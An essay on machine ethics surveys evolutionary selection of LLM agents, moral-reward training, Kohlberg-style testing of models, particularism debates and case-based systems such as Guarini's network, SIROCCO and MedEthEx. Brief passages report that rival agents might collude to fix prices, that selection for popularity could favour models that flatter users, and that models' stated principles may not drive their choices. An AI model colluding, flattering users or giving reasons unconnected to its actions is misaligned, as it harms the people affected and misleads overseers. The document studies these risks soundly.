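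All three models faced the same selection rules, so the differences between them must come largely from dispositions they had already learned in training. Wallach's objection still applies, because wealth decided which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents working for rival firms might cooperate to fix prices, and selection by wealth would favour that too. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

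### Rewards for moral choices

Most reinforcement learning on tasks rewards success. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) rewarded moral conduct instead, which makes their experiment one of the closest to what Wallach described in 2007.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, and in other runs against a second model that was also learning. The payoffs were like those above, except that a successful defector got 4 points instead of 5. The prompt left out the game's name and called the two moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not rely on descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma in its training data. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and each experiment was run five times. They then tested the models on four other games, using new names for the moves and an opponent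 that moved at random.

| Reward | What the model learned against tit for tat | In the other games |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect | Fell further short of both moral standards |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated | Almost never to do so | Kept to this rule |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate | Cooperated even where this lowered the total |
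| Its own points, with the penalty | To mix both moves but avoid the penalty | Fell further short of both moral standards |

The second reward is based on Kant's ethics of duty and the third on utilitarianism. With the third, the model learned the wrong lesson because of the game's payoffs. Two cooperators get 6 points between them, a cooperator and a defector get 4, and two defectors get 2. Switching from defection to cooperation therefore adds 2 points to the total whatever the other player does. The rule "always cooperate" fits the training rewards exactly as well as "do what is best for everyone", and the model seems to have learned the simpler rule. It did badly in one of the other games, where the best joint result sometimes required players to defect.

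A model that always cooperates is also easy to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, it would get 0 points in every round of this game while the opponent got 4. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but made models more vulnerable to selfish opponents. The model trained with the penalty was better protected, because in the tests it mostly defected after its opponent did.

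The training transferred to the other games, but only narrowly. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the model could not adjust. When they gave the trained models unrelated prompts with the same two labels and no payoffs, the models often chose in the pattern they had learned from the game. Part of what they had learned was evidently a habit tied to those labels. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too alike to show that the moral lesson generalised, and proposes training the model's reasoning as well as its choices.

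In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) used economic formulas to calculate what a selfish player and a morally motivated player would do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They then trained GPT-4o to imitate one or the other, without any trial and error. In both studies, the researchers had to write down the moral standard before the model could learn it. Tennant and colleagues see this as an advantage, because anyone can inspect the standard. It also makes their method a hybrid, because the model learns through practice to meet a goal set by stated principles.

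In an earlier experiment, from 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used a model's sense of ordinary morality, learned from text, to guide agents that learn by playing games. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of tests of moral competence, this reduced the agents' immoral actions by 39% without making them worse at the games.

### The child machine

The developmental approach is older than machine ethics. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the process to evolution, with the child program's structure corresponding to inherited traits, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found a weakness could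 think of a change to fix it. Because rewards and punishments alone convey little information, the teacher would also use language.

Turing was writing about intelligence in general. For moral education, Wallach turned to psychologists. Jean Piaget had watched children play marbles, and found that younger ones treated the rules as fixed by authority while older ones treated them as agreements that players could change. Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's account to six stages at three levels. One of his dilemmas was about Heinz, a man who considers stealing a drug he cannot afford in order to save his dying wife. Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave more than in whether they approved of the theft. The ages in this table come from *EMNLP* (2025), a study of language models in the role of teachers:

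| Level | Age | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional (stages 1 and 2) | Up to 9 | Heinz might go to prison |
| Conventional (stages 3 and 4) | 9 to 15 | A good husband would do it, or the law forbids it |
| Post-conventional (stages 5 and 6) | 15 and over | A life matters more than property |

The ages show roughly when people become able to reach each level, but many adults never reach the third. Wallach also mentioned Carol Gilligan, who criticised Kohlberg for undervaluing care and relationships. Anyone giving a machine a moral education would therefore have had to choose between rival accounts of moral development.

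Wallach's proposal also required a system that could develop in stages. Social robots were the obvious candidates because researchers were teaching them to read faces, gestures and tone of voice, as a small child learns to do. But Wallach noted that moral sensitivity had been only a minor concern in this research.

Language models learn about morality in nearly the opposite order from children. Children share toys, break promises and get scolded for years before they can follow an argument about justice, whereas a language model reads court judgments, moral philosophy and discussions of the Heinz dilemma during pretraining, before it has done anything that could help or harm anyone.

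### Mature answers without a childhood

Psychologists often measure moral development with the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest based on Kohlberg's theory. Respondents read a dilemma and rank the four most important of 12 considerations. The first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The P-score is the percentage of points that go to post-conventional considerations. Someone who ranked such considerations first and third on a dilemma would get 6 of the 10 points, or 60%.

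In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the test to language models in six languages. According to MINT Research, GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. ChatGPT and Llama 2 did no better than chance in Hindi. These models are now outdated, but the result was an early sign that a machine could give mature answers without a moral upbringing.

The result is good evidence against one version of the developmental view. If a person or machine had to pass through the earlier stages before recognising principled considerations, GPT-4 should have failed. But people taking the test only rank considerations that someone else has written. The test and its dilemmas had also been in print for decades, so GPT-4 may have been trained on discussions of them.

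We can also infer less from a machine's high score than from a person's. A person who scores high has usually spent years dealing with others, so we may expect other traits too, such as patience or a habit of keeping promises. A model with the same score lacks that history, so its score gives us no reason to expect those traits.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons models give in their own words. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had another language model sort the more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages. It placed 86% of the answers at stages 5 and 6, where about 20% of human adults reason, and 10% at stage 4, where about half of adults do. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged stage 5.17.

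Neither the prompt nor the dilemma made a significant difference. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a story about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. People usually vary more, reasoning from principle about one problem and from convention about another.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think alignment training has taught models to talk like morally mature people without the development behind such talk. The models indisputably lack that development, but Kasat and colleagues have little evidence about why they talk this way. A model's type of training made no significant difference to its stage, and the study included no models that had only been pretrained. Pretraining could explain the pattern equally well, because most writing about Heinz is by people who discuss ethics for a living.

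They also argue that a system that gives the same output for different problems is not reasoning about them. But their models gave answers at the same stage, and such answers can still differ. A moral philosopher would probably also discuss all six dilemmas at stage 5 or 6.

Their most worrying result is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave principled reasons for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4, which might mean that the reasons had little to do with the choices. However, Kohlberg's theory assigns stages to reasons rather than choices. Someone can decide against stealing the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a just legal system. Across all the models, reasons and choices matched fairly well.

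The study compared finished models of different sizes. A better test of development would score a single model at many points during training to see whether anything like Kohlberg's order appears.

### Where these routes survive in today's models

Language models show more traces of both evolution and staged development than the history of chatbots suggests. Turing's plan is the closest match to how they are trained. Developers teach a network mainly through language, add rewards, look for weaknesses, and decide which version to keep. But they leave out a childhood in which simple lessons come before difficult ones and the learner has to live with the people it has wronged.

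Evolution is also at work, though no developer planned it as moral education. Vallinder and Hughes argue that deployed agents already meet the three conditions for evolution: they differ from each other, newer ones learn from older ones, and users and companies keep the ones that do their jobs best. Fitness means being useful and popular, which is only loosely related to being good, so a model that flattered its users might do very well.

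Human writing also contains many of the norms that simulated evolution was supposed to produce. Reciprocity, fairness and the punishment of cheats have lasted for thousands of years, and people have written about all of them. Models can learn these norms from text far faster than simulated creatures could evolve them. Models can also learn about duties to infants and animals, which would not have evolved in creatures selected for the points they scored.

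A written record doesn't show how well a norm will hold up among agents that profit from breaking it. In Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game experiment, models differed in ways that a questionnaire about generosity would probably have missed. Evolution therefore looks more useful for testing moral agents than for teaching them. Moral rewards do seem to add something to what models learn from reading, since Gemma learned to act on a rule and kept to it in new games, but the evidence comes from a very small model and very simple choices.

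The evidence for staged development is thinner. The closest thing to a moral curriculum in these studies is a run in which Tennant and colleagues rewarded Gemma for selfish play during the first 500 episodes and for moral play during the next 500. Gemma partly unlearned its selfish play, and in later tests it played much like the models that had received only moral rewards. They designed the run to test whether a model can unlearn selfish play, and the results give no sign that the selfish stage improved the final model.

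The order of lessons may still matter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models that first read an explanation of principles drew different conclusions from the same examples. Researchers could test the developmental route directly by training two copies of a model on the same moral material, one in Kohlberg's order and the other in random order, and comparing how they act without being told what is at stake.

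## Learning moral principles from cases

Machine ethicists of the 2000s also proposed that machines could learn morality from cases people had already judged. Preference tuning resembles this proposal, but several early researchers wanted a machine that would judge new cases well and also derive a standard people could read, or at least name the earlier case it was following.

A machine can derive a readable standard only if people's judgments follow one. Philosophers disagree about whether those judgments do, and began citing neural networks in the debate in the late 1990s.

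### Whether moral skill needs principles

Jonathan Dancy, who had objected to Allen's view of principles, is the best-known moral particularist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists think an action is right or wrong because of its features in a particular context, not because of any moral principle. They reject absolute principles such as "lying is wrong". Dancy also rejects contributory principles, which state only that a feature counts for or against an action. For example, "lying counts against an action" allows that the good of saving a life might outweigh the lie.

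The main argument for particularism is that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. Defenders of principles reply that these changes may themselves follow rules. For example, humour may count in favour of a remark unless the remark would hurt someone.

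Particularism makes it hard to explain what anyone learns from a case. Nate Jackson points out in *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* that a particularist can't infer that a feature matters in a real case because it mattered in an imaginary one. The same problem would arise for a machine trained on many verdicts.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith turned this difficulty into an argument for principles. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. On hearing that breaking the promise saved a life, the person judges it right, and on hearing that many more people died as a result, wrong again. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

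1. Two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally.
2. So there is a list, perhaps an endless one, that pairs every non-moral description with a verdict.
3. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases.
4. They could not do this unless the right actions on the list had something in common that a learner can pick up.
5. A statement of what those actions have in common is a moral principle.

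Dancy denied the fourth step in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), a reply that came out a year before the paper it answered. He argued that people learn the word "bird" although no feature is common to all birds. Penguins don't fly, and some chicks have no feathers. Learners pick up what is typical of birds and apply the word to anything with enough typical features. They could learn "right" in the same way. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how, since a network can learn to sort examples without being given a rule.

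The philosopher Paul Churchland looked to neural networks for a different reason. He argued in *Rules* that no biological creature could search its many rules for the relevant ones and apply them in real time. His argument is about how a brain stores moral knowledge, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith were asking whether that knowledge fits a pattern, however a brain stores it. A network with no stored rules could therefore still prove them right.

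Dancy may also have conceded more than he wanted with the bird example. If flying and feathers count towards being a bird, they work much like contributory principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can judge new situations reliably only if a finite number of considerations matter and affect each other in regular ways. Some critics reply that people are not that reliable, and that their moral skill may fail when a situation is completely new.

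### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Marcello Guarini built the small network that Wallach had cited, the Moral Case Classifier, partly to test Dancy's suggestion. The version he published in 2013 has 57 units: 8 input, 24 hidden, 24 context and 1 output. Every case describes Jack or Jill either killing the other or allowing the other to die. Most cases also include motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people.

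The network receives a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase coded as a row of numbers. After each phrase, the context units copy the values of the hidden units and feed them back when the next phrase arrives. This short memory lets the hidden units represent the whole case by the end. During training, the target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In the first, the target stayed at 0 until the case was complete. In the second, which he called subcase training, the network also had to classify the case while it was still coming in. For example, in one case Jill kills Jack to defend herself and other innocent people, and many lives are saved. With subcase training, the target could become 1 once the network had received the phrase about her defending herself, instead of only after the last phrase. Subcase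 training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that Guarini could not train otherwise.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He reports results for particular kinds of case but gives no overall accuracy. The network classified all 33 test cases of killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and all 33 of allowing someone to die to escape such a burden as permissible. Both results match what it had learned from four training cases of each kind. These 66 cases make up about a quarter of the test set.

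To find out how the network did this, Guarini treated each case's 24 hidden values as a point in 24-dimensional space. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points differ most. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) plots all 326 cases this way. Along the direction of greatest difference, every permissible case was on one side of zero and every impermissible case was on the other. Schramowski and colleagues later found their moral direction in BERT in much the same way.

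Individual features also had regular effects. Adding killing, revenge or the suffering of innocent people to a case generally moved it further towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. The network developed this arrangement while learning to classify the cases, without being given information about which ones were similar.

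### A case on the wrong side of the line

Thought experiments like Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist case were especially useful for Guarini's argument. In Thomson's case, you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with abortion after rape, and some people who opposed such abortions changed their minds. Guarini wanted to know how someone could see two cases as alike while still judging them differently.

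He trained the network to accept disconnection, which allows someone to die, and to reject killing for the same purpose. He then looked at a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, avoiding nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, but placed it closer to the permissible cases in its internal space.

Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group of points is. In one dimension, it is a point's distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. If a case is 4 units from the average of the impermissible cases, and their standard deviation is 1, its Mahalanobis distance from that group is 4. If it is also 6 units from the average of the permissible cases, and their standard deviation is 3, its distance from that group is 2, so it counts as closer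 to the permissible cases.

Guarini also tested the features separately. Given only that Jill kills Jack, the network output "impermissible". When he replaced the killing with a meaningless filler and kept the escape from the burden, it output "permissible". He concluded that, in this network, killing counts against an action and escaping a burden counts in its favour. The hidden units give more weight to the escape, and the output unit gives more weight to the killing.

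He argued that if "killing to escape a burden" counted only as an indivisible whole, nothing would explain its position among the other cases. A network with no general tendencies would also have nothing to apply to a new case and would have to store a separate verdict for each one. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had already doubted that Dancy's view could explain why some cases are more alike than others.

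Dancy's position is more moderate than the view that features never count separately. He allows that a feature can count for or against an action by default, though other features can cancel or reverse its effect. Guarini answered with three stories about a large man blocking the only way out of a cave. The people inside can save themselves by killing him, wounding him badly, or asking him to make an effort and move. Killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to move. This would be hard to explain if saving everyone cancelled the moral weight of killing, so killing must still count against the action even when the people in the cave are right to do it.

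Guarini avoided the opposite extreme, because he thought a feature's direction could stay fixed while its weight changed with the circumstances. Planning makes a murder during a bank robbery worse, for instance, but careful planning in a just war may make the killing less bad. He also described a possibility between the two camps, in which a network might have strong general tendencies with too many qualifications for anyone to write down. Its judgments would then follow a pattern, but the pattern would be useless as a principle because it would be too long for people to reason with.

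The experiment gives Dancy's opponents only modest support. Guarini chose the verdicts, and a network trained on verdicts that depend consistently on a few features will learn to weigh those features. Subcase training may have strengthened the effect, because it trains the network on how each added phrase affects the verdict. Mahalanobis distance also favours the more scattered group, and Guarini knew of no evidence that people judge the similarity of moral cases this way. He himself called the network crude and toy-like.

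People also had to describe each case using the network's existing inputs. Guarini gives the example of rape and slavery, which are alike because both violate someone's autonomy. A network without an input for autonomy could not detect this similarity, and he thought that adding a new concept might require retraining the network on every case.

### Precedents for engineers

Other researchers built systems whose reasons people could read. Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist who worked on law and education, based his system SIROCCO on published decisions by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The society's code requires engineers to put public safety first and to keep clients' information confidential. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argued that such provisions are too abstract to apply by deduction and get their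 meaning largely from the cases in which the board has applied them.

In one case, tenants sue the owner of their building over repairs. An engineer working for the owner's lawyer finds structural defects that threaten the tenants' lives, and the lawyer tells him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit. To use SIROCCO, someone first translates the story into a restricted language that lists who did what and in what order. The program looks for past cases with similar facts, then compares the most promising ones in more detail, including the order of events. It returns the code provisions and past cases that seem relevant, and may also indicate that one provision could override another. For this case, the results would include the duties of confidentiality and public safety, and a past case in which safety took priority.

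McLaren wanted SIROCCO to give people material for their own decision about whether the engineer acted wrongly, and it doesn't make that decision itself. When he compared its suggestions with the provisions and cases the board had cited, SIROCCO did better than an ordinary full-text search.

### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wanted a machine to derive moral principles on its own. They started from W. D. Ross's theory that people have several basic duties, any of which can be outweighed by another. Ross did not think it useful to look for exact principles for resolving conflicts between duties, but the Andersons looked for them in the verdicts of ethicists.

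With Chris Armen, they described a first system in *MedEthEx* (2006). It covers one dilemma: a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. For each option, a person scores three duties from −2, a serious violation, to 2, full satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear of medicine:

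| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the patient's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Do good | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Accepting the refusal scores only 1 for autonomy because, owing to fear, the decision was not fully autonomous. Ethicists say the worker should try again, so this case gives the system a positive example, with differences of −2, 4 and 4. Reversing the two options gives a negative example, with differences of 2, −4 and −4.

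The system learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with a rule so general that any option beats any other, then adds minimum values for the differences between options until the rule no longer fits any negative examples. If the rule then misses some positive examples, the system adds an alternative condition to cover them.

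It learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or seriously fail to do good. The output is "try again" when trying again scores no more than 2 points below accepting on autonomy, and scores higher on avoiding harm or at least 3 points higher on doing good. The antibiotic case meets these conditions, so the output is "try again". If the patient had refused after careful thought because of a long-held religious belief, accepting would score 2 on autonomy. Trying again would then score 3 points lower, so the output would be "accept".

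With these scores, the dilemma has only 18 possible forms. The system learned the principle from four of them, and ethicists agreed with its answers on the other 14. The Andersons believed that no one had stated this principle before. The result is striking, but the person who decides that the patient's fear limits his autonomy has already made much of the moral judgment.

The Andersons' later system, *GenEth* (2014), lets an ethicist add new duties and features while working through cases with the program, which flags contradictions and prompts for cases that would resolve them. They used it to find principles for four areas, including reminders to take medicine and assisted driving. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, then each answered 28 multiple-choice questions. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances (88%).

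*A hybrid bottom-up and top-down approach to machine medical ethics* (van Rysewyk, 2015) reports that a machine combining past cases with ethical theories matched what medical professionals did, but in only six simulations.

In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015), Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University tested a system that compared a new dilemma either with individual solved cases or with generalizations built from similar cases. The generalizations worked better as the number of solved cases grew. The system could also list its reasons. In one dilemma, a reason it listed for throwing a bomb was that this would prevent a bad outcome without using the harm from the explosion as the means. The system's better performance with generalizations supports a practical version of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim, since the generalizations capture what the cases have in common.

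### What preference tuning gained and lost

Preference tuning also generalizes from examples that people have judged. In that broad sense, developers took the route that Guarini, McLaren and the Andersons explored. But preference tuning produces a reward model with a very large number of parameters instead of a principle, and that model scores answers without citing precedents. Delphi likewise gave only a verdict. When a language model does state a principle, the developer may have written it, or the model may have generated it to fit an answer it had already reached.

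Language models can work from ordinary language and cover a wider range of cases than the earlier systems. Users of the Andersons' system had to score every duty, and SIROCCO's users had to translate each story by hand. A language model can identify from a few sentences about a frightened patient that fear may limit his autonomy, even if the description doesn't use the word "autonomy". It has also learned enough other concepts to identify what rape and slavery have in common. Each of the earlier systems would have needed a new set of cases or duties to move from a hospital to an engineering firm.

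Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines can learn properly from moral examples. Graff argues that morality can't be fully codified, and that people learn from examples in the right way because they share a human form of life. Graff still thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in limited areas of public morality. The objection applies less to language models than to Guarini's network, because they are trained on a written record of human life. But they still don't take part in that life.

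The most obvious loss with language models is that nobody can read the moral standard they apply. If ethicists thought MedEthEx gave too little weight to autonomy, they could find the condition responsible, change one number and see which of the 18 cases came out differently. A developer who finds the same fault in a language model can add examples and retrain it, but retraining may also change other behaviour, and the developer can test only a small part of that behaviour.

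Language models also lack a record of precedent that users can consult. An engineer who disagrees with SIROCCO can read the earlier case and argue that his own is different. A user who disagrees with a language model can ask for its reasons, but can't look up the labelers' choices that made its answer more likely. Labelers in preference tuning usually choose between answers without explaining why, so their reasons may never have been recorded.

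### Bringing precedents back

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington propose returning to cases to guide language models. They describe a public collection of judged cases that would supplement written principles. The process would start with questions that people might ask an AI system, such as a request for legal advice, and experts would identify the details that affect the right response. A language model would then vary these details to produce new cases, which members of the public would judge. The paper presented a plan for building a collection and did not show that a model trained on one would behave better.

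Chen and Zhang (2023), from the same group, tested precedents more directly in *Case Law Grounding*. They gave people and language models a community's past decisions on similar cases and asked them to decide new cases as that community would. In four of the five communities, using precedents produced significantly more accurate decisions than using written rules, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for language models. Accuracy here means agreement with the community, so a precedent that reflected a prejudice would help a model reproduce it.

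A community can correct precedents one at a time by overruling an old decision and removing it from the collection. However, the software still has to determine which past cases are similar, and nobody can read the standard it uses. McLaren's program at least compared facts that someone had written out.

### Recovering principles from people's choices

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the missing principles. A language model looks at pairs of answers and suggests why people preferred one to the other, for instance because it was more concise. Software groups similar suggestions, and the model checks how often each one predicts people's choices. The few that predict best become a short constitution. Another model then tries to reproduce the original choices using only this constitution.

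This works best when people's preferences differ from the model's own. When the researchers relabeled a dataset so that the worse answers were preferred, a model with the recovered constitution followed those preferences much better than a model without it. The constitution helped much less when people already preferred what the model would have chosen.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered principles are not unique. Suppose "choose the shorter answer" and "choose the answer with fewer warnings" pick the same answer in 950 of 1,000 pairs. Only the other 50 can show which principle people were following, and a slightly different sample might fit the other principle better. Two constitutions could therefore predict the old choices about equally well but conflict on new ones. MedEthEx had a similar problem in principle, but with 18 possible cases, ethicists could check every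 one.

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, a 2025 study by Movva, Milli and colleagues, examined seven sets of preference data. The researchers trained a network to find a limited number of features in which paired answers differ, had a language model describe each feature in words, and measured how well the features predicted people's choices. A small number of features accounted for most of the predictive success of ordinary reward models, whose workings nobody can read. The researchers found, for example, that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was toxic. After reversing the harmful votes, they trained a model that was 37% safer by their measure and no worse at other tasks.

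This restores part of what preference tuning lost, because someone can find a single bad standard in the data and correct it. It also bears on the dispute between Dancy and his critics, because if a short list of features predicts most of people's choices, those choices follow a pattern that people can partly state. But many of the features concern style, such as jokes and formatting, and the list may fail to predict the hardest moral choices. Its success on everyday answers does not show that a short list would work for a dying patient who refuses treatment.

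Both methods also describe the people who made the choices more directly than they describe a model trained on those choices, because pretraining has shaped the model too. To find out whether a chatbot followed the MedEthEx principle, a hospital would have to describe the 18 cases to it in several wordings and compare its answers with the ethicists'.
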